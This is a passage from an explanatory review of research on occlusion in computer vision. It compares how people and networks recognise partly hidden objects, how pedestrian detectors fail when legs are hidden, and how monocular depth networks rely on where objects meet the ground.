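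Zhu and colleagues then removed the positions from the second stage, leaving only a list of the detected parts. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points on unobstructed vehicles and 8.1 points on hidden ones. When they replaced the first stage with Faster R-CNN, trained to detect the same parts, accuracy fell by 1.7 and 19.5 points. The arrangement of parts therefore matters more when some are missing, at least for this model.

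The comparison with ordinary networks is less convincing. The part-voting model beat VGG-16 by only 4.4 points, and it had learned from boxes around 113 kinds of vehicle part, which the ordinary networks did not have. Without the positions in its second stage, it did worse than VGG-16. The full model was still between 6 and 26 points behind people, depending on how one counts the excluded answers.

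### Real occlusion and newer networks

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, found a much smaller gap. They cropped objects of 23 classes, including people, parrots and tigers, from videos in which other things naturally hid them. Twenty people each classified 200 images from a set of 552, using menus that narrowed from broad categories to a single class. The researchers excluded the results of the two people who did worst compared with others who saw the same images.

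They pretrained all the networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on unobstructed objects only. Swin, a transformer, performed best. A transformer cuts an image into small patches and repeatedly updates each patch's features using a weighted mixture of features from other patches. This mechanism is called attention. The weights depend on the image, so the network can give less influence to a patch that shows an occluder. The Swin version below was also trained with Mixup, a method that blends two images.

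| | Not hidden | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 16.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 20.1 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 23.9 |

Occlusion reduced people's accuracy nearly as much as the best network's, which suggests that missing information caused most of the loss. Each occlusion level contained 184 images, so the gap between people and Swin on the most hidden objects was about five images. Networks that did better on unobstructed objects generally did better on hidden ones too, and Kassaw and colleagues concluded that no model had a particular advantage under occlusion.

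The benchmark's images may make both people and networks look more robust to occlusion than they are, because the occluder is sometimes an object of the same class. If one zebra hides most of another, a network can get the right answer by classifying the zebra in front. The benchmark has no labels that would separate these cases from the others.

CompositionalNet, which explicitly models parts and occluders, performed worst of the 14 combinations of network and training method. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that it could not handle the greater variety of objects and scenes. Ordinary networks may still need a way to combine parts, but CompositionalNet's success with vehicles did not extend to animals.

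### Does the occluder's appearance matter?

Kassaw and colleagues also covered unobstructed images with artificial occluders. The table gives accuracy on the full test set when more than half of the object was hidden. DeiT and ViT are also transformers.

| | Real occluder | Black box | Zebra-print box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 59.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| DeiT | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
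| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ViT | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |

The zebra print lowered DeiT's accuracy by 39 points compared with a plain black box. Zebras are one of the 23 classes, so DeiT may often have answered "zebra". If so, a correlation between stripes and the label caused the errors, and the print acted as a shortcut as well as a corruption. Kassaw and colleagues do not report how often each wrong answer occurred. Swin lost only 3.5 points with the same print, so architecture or training can greatly reduce this kind of error.

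In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated the effect of an occluder's appearance from the effect of how much it hides. They covered parts of photographs of 196 types of car with generated irregular masks, filled with uniform grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. A network trained on unobstructed cars did worse with the textured occluders than with the grey ones, and vegetation and rubble did more harm than smoke. Covering the same share of the image removes about the same amount of information, so the extra errors must come mainly from what the occluder adds to the image.

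The occluder's appearance also affects people, though apparently only slightly. In King and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, 165 people saw a partly covered object for 150 milliseconds, then an unobstructed object for the same time, and judged whether the two were of the same kind. Accuracy was 93.0% without bars and between 85.5% and 87.4% with them. Among the three kinds of bar, only the difference between bars in scene colours and black bars was statistically significant.

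These percentages are not comparable with the networks' scores, because people could get 50% by guessing, whereas the networks had to choose among 1,000 classes. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the object, they recognised 86% of objects without bars, 75% with black bars and 71% with scene-coloured bars. Adding black bars therefore reduced recognition by 11 percentage points, while changing the bars from black to scene colours reduced it by only 4 more.

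A network can also include the occluder in what it reports as the object. In *Seeing Through the Tool*, Ho, Le and colleagues (2026) pasted surgical instruments over polyps in images from inside the bowel and asked networks to outline the polyps. They measured the overlap between each outline and the true area with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, with 40–60% of the polyp hidden, MedSAM scored 0.640 when the target was the whole polyp but 0.302 when it was the visible part. SAM 3 scored 0.618 for the whole polyp and 0.724 for the visible part.

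MedSAM marked much of the instrument as polyp. This raised its score on the usual measure, because part of the polyp was behind the instrument. The test gave each network a box around the entire polyp, including the hidden part, which may have encouraged the mistake. A network that just filled the box would have scored well on the whole-polyp measure.

### Why robustness to removed patches may not carry over

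Transformers often do well when researchers blank out patches of an image. According to Kassaw and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021) found that transformers handled this better than convolutional networks did. Naseer and colleagues suggested that attention lets a transformer give more weight to the visible patches and less to the blank ones.

A blank patch is easy for a network to ignore because it has no texture or parts that could suggest another object. If it lines up with the patches the network divides the image into, it also leaves the neighbouring ones intact. Removing patches at random tends to leave a little of every part of an object visible, while a tree may hide the whole front of a car. Good results with blank patches are therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise objects behind things like trees.

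In Kassaw and colleagues' tests, the best Swin lost 10.5 points when black boxes covered more than half of the object, and 29.7 points when real occluders did. The real occlusions appeared in different images, which may explain some of this difference. ViT, by contrast, scored much better with real occluders than with black boxes. The models ranked in broadly the same order across types of occlusion, so artificial occluders can still help researchers compare models, but accuracy with them was a poor estimate of accuracy in real scenes.

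The pattern of the covered area also matters. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 18 types of military vehicle. The researchers covered between 0 and 100% of each image with grey, using small dots to imitate snow, thin streaks to imitate rain, six vertical bars, or an edge that moved across the image. Their robustness score is the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by the accuracy without occlusion.

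| | Unobstructed accuracy | Snow | Rain | Bars | Moving edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| Newer, larger transformer | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 81.1% | 78.8% |

The two older models were equally accurate on unobstructed vehicles. The transformer was much more robust to snow and rain, but the two were almost equal with the moving edge. Covering about 80% of the image with bars lowered the newer model's accuracy by 21.6 points, while rain lowered it by 60.2. Every occluder was the same grey, so neither colour nor a familiar texture can explain the difference.

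Two explanations fit these results. One is that small dots can spoil nearly every local feature, while an edge or a bar leaves large areas untouched. The other is that scattered occlusion leaves many small fragments of the vehicle, which the network has to combine. People cope better with such patterns, so the information needed to recognize the vehicle may well still be there. When Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with thin lines or grids, the gap between people and Swin was much larger than with solid boxes, although only five people took part in each of these tests. Squares of up to 4 pixels also widened the gap, while squares of 8 pixels or more had less effect. Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide, so smaller squares can damage every patch without fully covering any.

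### What training on occluded images gains

If networks fail because occluded examples are too rare in training, adding more should help, and it often does. But the gain depends on how closely the added occluders resemble those in the test. King and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small ImageNet pictures, then tested it with patches in each image's own colours. Accuracy was 61.6% without patches in training, 62.3% with black patches, and 65.7% with coloured ones. The black patches also hid parts of objects, so hiding parts during training was not enough to produce the larger gain.

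Gijzen and colleagues combined training with a way to remove the occluder's appearance. Their method compares each image with unobstructed examples, marks unfamiliar areas as occluders, and paints them grey. It also estimates how much of the image is covered and chooses from a set of networks, each trained with grey patches up to a different level of occlusion. Each network tended to do best near the highest level it had trained on, and no single network was best at every level.

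On a summary measure of accuracy across occlusion levels, the full method scored 23.7 points higher than ordinary training and 18.5 points higher than training on cars covered with vegetation. Training with vegetation alone therefore gained only about 5 points. The rest of the gain came from painting over the occluder and choosing a suitable network, which suggests that corruption was a large part of the problem.

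Finding the occluder becomes harder as it covers more of the image. At 20% coverage, the AUC for telling covered pixels from uncovered ones was 0.956 for vegetation and 0.944 for rubble. At 80% coverage, it fell to 0.668 and 0.584, much closer to chance. All the occlusion was artificial, so the gains with real foliage could be smaller.

Extra training on unobstructed images can appear to reduce robustness, measured here as average accuracy across all levels of snow divided by accuracy on unobstructed images. When van Woerden and colleagues trained only a new last layer for one CLIP model, accuracy on unobstructed vehicles rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, but robustness fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% both before and after, so most of the apparent loss comes from dividing by a higher starting accuracy. Training the whole network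 gave an average of about 42%. The new last layer did reduce accuracy when snow covered 30% of the image, from 49.1% to 43.1%.

Training with occluders could teach a network to ignore the occluder's features, rely less on context or use the arrangement of parts. Better results after such training therefore do not prove that a lack of occluded examples caused the original failures.

### Failures without misleading surroundings

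Networks can also have trouble with partly hidden objects when the background plays no direct part in the comparison. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested whether the features of 31 pretrained networks reflect the direction an object faces. For each photograph, they discarded the background patches and ranked 162 computer-generated views of the same object by how well their features matched. Most families of networks ranked the views less accurately when less of the object was visible. The DeiT III family hardly declined, but only because its scores were low at every level of occlusion.

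Yeasmin and colleagues then adjusted each view's score using the scores of views from similar angles. This should help if a network's errors are small and scattered around the right answer. The adjustment improved the ranking in 72% of cases when the object was mostly visible but only 53% when it was mostly hidden, and made it worse in 41% of cases where no more than a quarter of the object was visible. Hidden objects therefore often produced errors too disordered for neighbouring views to correct. Missing information could cause these errors. The occluder could also cause them, because attention can mix its features into the object's patches before the other patches are discarded.

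Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, went further and built a training set without correlations between the scene and the label. They used 40 computer models of objects in each of 11 classes and rendered each model under 1,000 conditions, producing 440,000 images. The background was constant, every object had the same plain kind of surface, and the camera and light positions were random and unrelated to the class. They generated the test images the same way.

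Even so, a ResNet correctly classified only 75% of new images of the same objects, and a ViT 58%. The errors did not cluster at particular viewpoints or under particular lighting.

Their method for finding more failures, CMA-Search, starts with a correctly classified image. It generates random variations of the camera's settings, renders them, and selects those that most reduce the probability of the correct class. It then draws new variations around the selected ones and repeats the process until the network makes a mistake or 15 rounds have passed. In over 71% of cases, it found a mistake after changing the camera's settings by less than 3.6%. Changing the lights produced mistakes in 33% of cases.

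These failures are less surprising than they sound, because a network that gets a quarter of random images wrong is likely to make mistakes on images close to many of those it gets right. The search also looks for the worst nearby view, so the 71% figure overstates how often a random small camera movement would cause an error. Finally, the training set still allowed some shortcuts, since with only 40 models in a class, a network could learn accidental details of their shapes.

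The images contained no occluders, so the experiment does not directly explain failures under occlusion. But it does show that a network that recognises a car from one position and misses it from another has not necessarily learned a misleading link between cars and roads. A network that misses a car covered by a hedge may not have learned such a link either.

### How much each explanation can account for

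Missing information most plausibly explains the largest share of the networks' loss of accuracy in Kassaw and colleagues' test, where people's loss was 88% as large as the best network's and 73% as large as VGG-16's. The share is much less certain in Zhu and colleagues' test on vehicles. VGG-16 lost 32 percentage points, while people made errors on between 7% and 27% of the images, depending on how the excluded answers are counted. If people would have recognised every unobstructed vehicle, missing information could account for between a fifth and more than four-fifths of VGG-16's loss. These estimates are rough because people and networks may have failed on different images.

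The occluder's features seem to account for a smaller but substantial part. In Kassaw and colleagues' artificial tests, replacing a black box with a pasted object produced about a third of the total loss in ResNet-50 and the best Swin, and about an eighth in DeiT. ViT did better with the pasted object, perhaps because a large black box was unlike anything in its training images. A lack of occluded examples and a failure to combine parts probably contribute too, but the experiments do not separate them well enough to estimate how much each contributes.

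The share due to context shortcuts is also unknown. Most objects in these comparisons were in their usual surroundings, where a shortcut tends to help. The clearest evidence still comes from Wang and colleagues' vehicle detector, in which giving context less weight helped most when the vehicle was heavily hidden and the detector had to search the whole image.

One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would show people and networks the same visible pixels of an object and give them the same answer choices. They would fill the covered area with either grey or a real occluder, place the object in usual or unusual surroundings, and keep its visible parts in position or rearrange them. They would also train two copies of each network, one with occluded images and one without. If a context shortcut were responsible, unusual surroundings would lower accuracy more when less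 of the object was visible, and the wrong answers would tend to be objects that belong in those surroundings.

Such an experiment would need many more images than the existing comparisons. If accuracy is around 75% and each condition uses different objects, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,200 images per condition. Kassaw and colleagues' human test used 184 at each occlusion level. Using the same objects in every condition would reduce the number needed, but each person should then see only one version of each object, because recognising it once would make the other versions easier to recognise.

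## Pedestrian detectors when the lower body is hidden

Parked cars, low walls and other pedestrians often hide only a person's legs. A detector that relied on seeing legs would fail in ordinary traffic, where a miss can be dangerous. Detectors do miss people more often when their legs are hidden, but there is little evidence on whether a learned shortcut is the cause.

### How pedestrian detectors are scored

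Most tests of pedestrian detectors use much the same overlap rule as the vehicle tests. The area shared by the detector's box and the annotated box, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least one half. This ratio is called *intersection over union* (IoU).

In several major datasets of street images, the annotated box covers the whole person, including hidden parts. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for CityPersons, a set of German street photographs. Annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of anything they cannot see, and that line determines the box.

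This rule matters more when the legs are hidden than when the head is. Suppose a car covers the lower 55% of a person's height, and the detector draws its box exactly around the visible part. The IoU is 0.45, so the test counts a missed person and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person. If a sign covered only the head, a box around the rest of the body would easily pass.

To compare detectors, researchers choose nine confidence thresholds that give between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image, then average the miss rates on a logarithmic scale:

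log-average miss rate = exp(1/9 × Σ log(miss rate at each threshold)).

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results on CityPersons for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. For people who were at least 65% visible, the log-average miss rate was 11.0% for CSP and 8.7% for F2DNet. For less visible people, it was 49.3% for CSP and 32.6% for F2DNet. Researchers usually rank detectors by the miss rate for the more visible group, which leaves out anyone visible only from the waist up.

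Feifel and colleagues object that this can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. They propose separate scores for people behind objects, people behind other people, and clearly visible people within about 22 metres, a limit they base on emergency braking at 30 km/h.

### Seven detectors from 0 to 99% occlusion

The threshold for "heavy" occlusion is 35% of the pedestrian hidden in the CityPersons dataset but 80% in the EuroCity Persons dataset. Gilroy and colleagues therefore built a test with narrower occlusion ranges. Its 724 images show 820 people, some behind real objects and some behind objects pasted into the image. Each of the ten ranges, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, includes at least 55 people.

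In a test of seven detectors trained on COCO, the share of people found generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, although for RetinaNet the fall began at about 30%. SSD and SSDlite found the most people under heavy occlusion, but they gave roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. For one partly hidden person, SSD produced 84 boxes, of which one was correct.

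Gilroy and colleagues measured occlusion by adapting a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) assigns 9% of the body's surface to the head, 9% to each arm, 18% to each half of the torso and 18% to each leg. A person hidden from the hips down is therefore 54% hidden, just past the point where most of the detectors began to fail.

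Gilroy and colleagues also asked whether detectors depend on seeing a head. They tested three of the detectors separately on images of 568 people with a visible head and 252 without. Performance fell with increasing occlusion in both groups, so they concluded that the detectors were not biased towards visible heads. But this only shows that a visible head does not prevent the decline. Detectors could still perform better at any given level of occlusion when the head is visible.

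### Which hidden joints go with missed people

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied individual body parts on a far larger scale, using 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, each at least 60 pixels tall. Annotators had marked 17 joints on every person, including the eyes, ears and nose, and recorded whether each joint was hidden or visible.

For each joint, the measure is a difference between two miss rates:

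difference = miss rate when the joint is hidden − miss rate when it is visible.

The researchers call this the Equal Opportunity Difference, a term from fairness research. They averaged it over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the overall miss rate was 22.5%. The difference was 21.1 percentage points for joints in the lower body (hips, knees and ankles), 12.2 for the upper body (shoulders, elbows and wrists) and 4.7 for the head. The increase in misses was therefore 1.73 times as large for hidden lower-body joints as for hidden upper-body joints.

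Individual detectors differ widely from that average. The table compares two joints at the same threshold. It gives the increases in percentage points and the ratio calculated from them.

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle hidden | Left shoulder hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | +6.4 | +5.2 | 1.2 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | +11.7 | +9.3 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | +32.9 | +13.7 | 2.4 |
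| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | +32.7 | +14.7 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned | 22.9% | +20.9 | +12.7 | 1.6 |
| CSP | 25.1% | +16.8 | +13.6 | 1.2 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | +28.7 | +15.7 | 1.8 |
| MGAN | 41.9% | +31.8 | +15.5 | 2.1 |

For Cascade R-CNN, F2DNet and CSP, a hidden ankle mattered only slightly more than a hidden shoulder. Cascade R-CNN also missed the fewest people. It was trained on several large datasets, and if EuroCity Persons was one of them, it had an unfair advantage in this test. The study also compares detectors at the same score threshold, 0.25, rather than at the same number of false alarms, and that score can mean different things in different detectors.

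The two general-purpose YOLO models have the highest ratios, perhaps partly because they were trained on COCO. COCO boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, but this test required full-length boxes. Fine-tuning the smaller model on CityPersons, which has full-length boxes, cut the ankle difference from 32.7 to 20.9 points.

That reduction came partly from the fine-tuned model missing more people whose left ankle was visible. If the left ankle was hidden in 39% of people, which is the average for all joints, the original model would have missed about 7% of people with a visible left ankle and 40% of those with a hidden one. The fine-tuned model would have missed about 15% and 36%. The rise from 7% to 15% would then account for most of the reduction.

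Khoshkdahan and colleagues also used the joint positions to identify people whose legs were straight and close together. The detectors missed these people more often than people with bent knees or legs apart, by 6.8 points on average. They missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or back (by 6.3 points). People standing still at a crossing often have their legs together, and people crossing in front of the car usually appear from the side.

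Rarity does not obviously explain these results. The detectors missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Back views were the least common and the easiest to detect. However, these proportions come from the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the mix of postures may have been different.

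### Have detectors learned that people have visible legs?

Legs are a core feature, so any detector that uses them properly will be less certain when they are hidden. This drop in certainty alone doesn't show that the detector has learned to reject anyone without visible legs. The detector would be relying on a shortcut if it treated missing legs as evidence against a person, so that hiding the legs hurt detection more than hiding an equally informative part of the body.

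The comparison by Khoshkdahan and colleagues cannot show this, because they observed people in ordinary street scenes and did not choose which joints to hide. People with hidden ankles tend to be more hidden overall, since a car that covers the hips usually covers the knees and ankles too. By the burns rule, the lower body makes up 54% of the body's surface and the upper body without the head 36%. If misses rose in proportion to the area hidden, hiding the whole lower body would cause 1.5 times as many extra misses as hiding the whole upper body without the head. The observed ratio was 1.73. This comparison is rough, because the study covered single joints rather than whole regions, but the amount hidden could plausibly explain much of the difference.

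The study also counts a joint as hidden when the person's own body covers it. A hip can hide a wrist, and both eyes are hidden when someone faces away, with little loss of visible body area in either case. Wrists and eyes were each hidden in nearly half of the people. Other objects are probably the cause more often when ankles are hidden than when wrists or eyes are, so the ranking of joints partly compares people behind cars with people who are facing away.

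Crowding is another possible cause. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) notes that legs and hands are often hidden in crowded scenes. In such scenes, a detector's clean-up step can delete a correct box because it overlaps a neighbour's, whichever part of the body is hidden. A box that stops at the waist can also count as a miss even if the detector recognised the person, as in the car example.

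Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, the person's size in the image. Their results barely changed when they included only people taller than 110 pixels. They could use the same annotations to compare people with equal numbers of hidden joints, and to separate people hidden by crowds from those hidden by parked cars, as Feifel and colleagues propose. This would remove some of the ambiguity, but less reliably than changing the images.

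### Covering the legs on purpose

To test whether a detector depends on legs, researchers would take images of fully visible people and cover either the legs or an equally large part of the upper body. They would keep the person, background, neighbours and occluder the same. They would set the threshold to give equally many false alarms in both conditions and count a box around only the visible part as a correct detection. They would also place the occluder beside the person, covering nothing, to measure how much its presence disturbs the detector. They would then train a second detector on images with the legs covered at random. If it lost less accuracy when the legs were hidden, the first detector's dependence on legs must have come from its training images.

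Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, came close to testing part of this. They used KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, and pasted either a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper half or a brick wall over the lower half. They trained three small YOLO detectors, one on whole people, one on upper halves and one on lower halves. The table gives average precision for pedestrians.

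| Detector trained on | Unaltered images | Upper half covered | Lower half covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole people | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Upper halves | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
| Lower halves | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.638 |

The whole-person detector stopped detecting the person in 8.3% of the 314 test images (about 26) when the wall covered the upper half of the body, compared with 1.0% (about 3) when it covered the lower half. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found instead that covering the lower half did more harm.

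The experiment is inconclusive because a cardboard box and a brick wall look different and did not cover equal areas. The detector had also trained on real street scenes, which presumably showed people behind cars more often than people with boxes in front of their faces. Unfamiliar images can reduce detections even when nothing is hidden. Converting the photographs to grey lost 14.3% of the detections, more than either occluder did.

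The half-body detectors give some evidence that pixels outside the target affect the score. Covering the upper body with a box lowered the lower-body detector's score from 0.845 to 0.787, although the lower body remained fully visible. The detector may have used the upper body as context, or the box may have interfered with its features.

A driving simulator could supply the missing controls. In *Occlusion for Free*, a study of how to recognise occlusion, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) rendered 573 scenes in the CARLA simulator with and without the occluding objects to measure exactly how much of each of 3,293 pedestrians was visible. The same technique could hide just the legs and keep the rest of the scene identical.

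### Remedies that did not carry over to new streets

Onyenweaku and colleagues also trained current detectors on real photographs. A YOLOv8 detector trained on KITTI missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. These rates are for single images, but a car's camera takes many images of the same person, so only crash investigations can begin to show how often such misses lead to harm.

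They tried three standard remedies: covering parts of the training images, giving the detector a depth estimate as well as the colour image, and adding an attention mechanism meant to favour visible parts. The table shows how each remedy changed average precision compared with the same detector without it.

| Remedy | Training and test images | All pedestrians | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid of squares | KITTI | +0.009 | +0.041 |
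| Covering random patches | CityPersons | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Adding estimated depth | KITTI | −0.023 | −0.012 |
| Attention to visible parts | KITTI | −0.030 | −0.055 |

The attention result comes from a single training run of a smaller detector, so it is weak evidence about attention in general. Only the grid of squares clearly helped, and only on KITTI.

To test the detectors elsewhere, the researchers labelled 1,290 pedestrians in 350 images of streets in Lagos, Nigeria. The KITTI-trained detector's average precision fell by about half, from 0.881 to 0.448. Training with the grid of squares gave 0.415, but results varied too much between training runs for this to be clear evidence of harm.

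Moving from Germany to Nigeria cannot by itself explain the loss. A detector trained on CityPersons, whose photographs also come from German cities, scored 0.715 on CityPersons and 0.736 on the Lagos images. The datasets differ in size, variety, crowding, camera and annotation rules, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. KITTI may contain more regularities that hold only on the streets where it was recorded, but nobody has identified them. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so it is unclear whether hidden people accounted for much of the loss.

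### Recognising that a person is hidden

Depth failed as a remedy partly because a depth estimate inside an occluded person's box often belongs to the object in front. Onyenweaku and colleagues turned this error into a signal of occlusion. Some systems judge a person's distance from where the feet meet the ground, a point that a car can hide completely. This method uses the height of the box instead:

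distance from height = focal length × real height ÷ height in pixels.

If the box covers the whole person, including the hidden part, an occluder does not change the distance estimated from the box's height. A second network estimates the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. For one visible pedestrian, the height-based estimate was 10.5 metres and the depth-based estimate was 10.7. For a pedestrian behind an occluder, the height-based estimate was 20.8 metres, but the depth-based estimate was only 13.6 because the occluder was nearer.

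The method ranks people by how likely they are to be occluded, using the nearest depth multiplied by the box height in pixels. For visible people of similar stature, this product is about the same at any distance, because height in pixels halves when depth doubles. A nearer occluder lowers the product. The focal length and average stature scale every product equally, so they don't affect the ranking.

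On KITTI, the AUC for telling heavily occluded pedestrians from visible ones was 0.909. Distance alone gave 0.624, so the score did not merely reflect distance. The AUC was lower for partly occluded pedestrians, at 0.775, and in the simulator, at 0.819, where the researchers supplied perfect bounding boxes.

A robot could use this signal to slow down or plan more cautiously near someone it has detected, but the signal cannot recover the 27% of largely occluded people the detector missed. Using annotated boxes to include missed people still gave an AUC of 0.888, but a deployed detector would not have those boxes.

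The method also depends on the detector estimating where the hidden part of the body ends. Of the largely occluded people it detected, 15% had boxes more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of visible people. Much shorter boxes would have failed the overlap test and counted as misses, so the true share may be higher. In a trial with the researchers' own robot on a real road, a simple version of the signal did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

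### Pedestrian detectors that use context on purpose

Some detectors are designed to use information from around the person. *SSA-CNN* (2019) describes one called PCN, which has separate sub-networks for body parts and context. Others use the fact that people's apparent size changes predictably with distance. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses this perspective effect to improve a detector's output.

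In *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that context can support a detection when an important part of the body is hidden, because people are often on pavements or bicycles but seldom in the air. One part of their network compares the features inside a proposed box with those in a larger rectangle around it. The best rectangle was 1.8 times as tall as the box but no wider. They suggest that the areas above and below a person are more informative, while the areas to the sides often contain other people.

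On CityPersons, this step lowered the miss rate from 46.8% to 41.4% for people more than 35% hidden, and from 13.2% to 11.7% for less hidden people. Both are relative reductions of about 11%, so the step did not help especially with occlusion. Much of the improvement could come from better placement of boxes rather than knowledge of pavements, because the network subtracts the features of the surrounding area from those of the box, which lowers the score when part of the person lies outside it. The final network still made some false detections in occluded regions, and the researchers did not test it on people in unusual places.

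Context may also help less when a detector is already good. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, compared several detectors with and without an added context cue. The cue lowered miss rates of 48% and 35% by about 5 points each but barely changed one of 19%. They did not measure the effect separately for occluded people, and the better detector may already have been using some of the same information. Many of the better detector's false alarms were vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights, and they thought it needed a better view of the area above and below each box to avoid them.

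### Children and wheelchair users

Rules based on typical height, posture or surroundings could work badly for people who differ from the average. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. According to *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), that study used methods that predate neural networks, but later work found a similar problem in older neural detectors.

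A shortage of children in the training images could contribute to a higher miss rate for children, but so could occlusion. A wall one metre high hides about 57% of the height of an adult who is 1.75 metres tall, and 91% of the height of a child who is 1.1 metres tall. A detector with no bias against children would still miss more children than adults behind that wall. A fair comparison would match children and adults by how much of the body is visible and by their size in the image.

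Images of wheelchair users would be a useful test of whether detectors rely on seeing a standing person with two separate legs. Wheelchair users' legs are bent, and wheels or a frame may cover part of them, even when nothing stands between the person and the camera. A detector that relied on standing legs should therefore miss wheelchair users more often than equally visible people on foot. The test requires street images that label wheelchair users separately, which few collections do. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an older collection of more than 17,000 images that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but only in indoor settings such as hospitals.

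Newer collections cover traffic scenes. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced one that includes people with wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. *PMMA* (2026) provides more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians and tests seven detectors on them. Training on such images could reduce misses. But to find out whether existing detectors depend on standing legs, researchers would have to test them on these images before retraining, because a retrained detector would no longer show what ordinary training had taught it.

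## Distance estimated from where an object meets the ground

A car that detects a pedestrian must also estimate how far away the person is. In a single image, the two most useful cues are how large the person looks and where their feet touch the ground. Several networks have learned to depend almost entirely on the ground cue because it is so reliable in ordinary driving images, but even a low wall can hide it.

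### Two ways to read distance from one image

The *size rule* is the formula that Onyenweaku and colleagues used to estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of the box. With f for the focal length and h for the height in the image, both in pixels, and H for the true height in metres, the distance is

Z = f × H ÷ h.

The *ground rule* uses the camera's height Y above the road and the number of pixels y between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground:

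Z = f × Y ÷ y.

For example, take a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, mounted 1.65 metres above the road. A person 1.75 metres tall who stands 15 metres away is 84 pixels high in the image and touches the ground 79 pixels below the horizon. At 30 metres, both numbers halve.

The size rule requires the object's true height. If the network mistook a child 1.1 metres tall for an adult of 1.75 metres, it would place the child at 24 metres instead of 15. The ground rule doesn't depend on what the object is or how tall it is, so it works equally well for a child, a dog or a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. But it assumes that the road is flat, that the object rests on it, and that the camera's height and the horizon's position are known.

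Driving data nearly always meet these conditions. In KITTI's German street scenes, the camera is fixed to the car, most roads are close to flat, and cars and people stand on them. A network can therefore learn to link each row of pixels to a fixed distance. However, the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way as the car rocks or the road slopes. A network that ignored a shift of that size could place the person at 17 metres instead of 15. That error is fairly small, but the same shift could make an object at 50 metres appear to be at 86.

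The spurious correlation is between a row of the image and a distance; the geometry itself is not spurious. The correlation breaks when the camera tilts or is mounted at a different height, or when something covers the point of contact.

### Cars moved and resized separately

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which rule networks use by changing an object's size and vertical position separately. They cut cars and a few other objects out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty places in other KITTI images, such as a free lane. Then they simulated moving each object up to three times as far away. In one set of images, the object both shrank and moved towards the horizon, as it would in reality. In another it moved but kept its size, and in a third it shrank but kept its point of contact with the road.

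They ran these tests on MonoDepth, a convolutional network that estimates a distance for every pixel, and on three other networks. When size and position changed together, three of the four networks gave roughly the right relative distance. When only the position changed, the networks' estimates still roughly followed the distance, with a moderate bias and, at least for MonoDepth, more variability. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed, even when a car shrank to a third of its size.

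The networks made some use of size, since their estimates got worse when that cue was removed. But when size and position disagreed, the estimates followed position.

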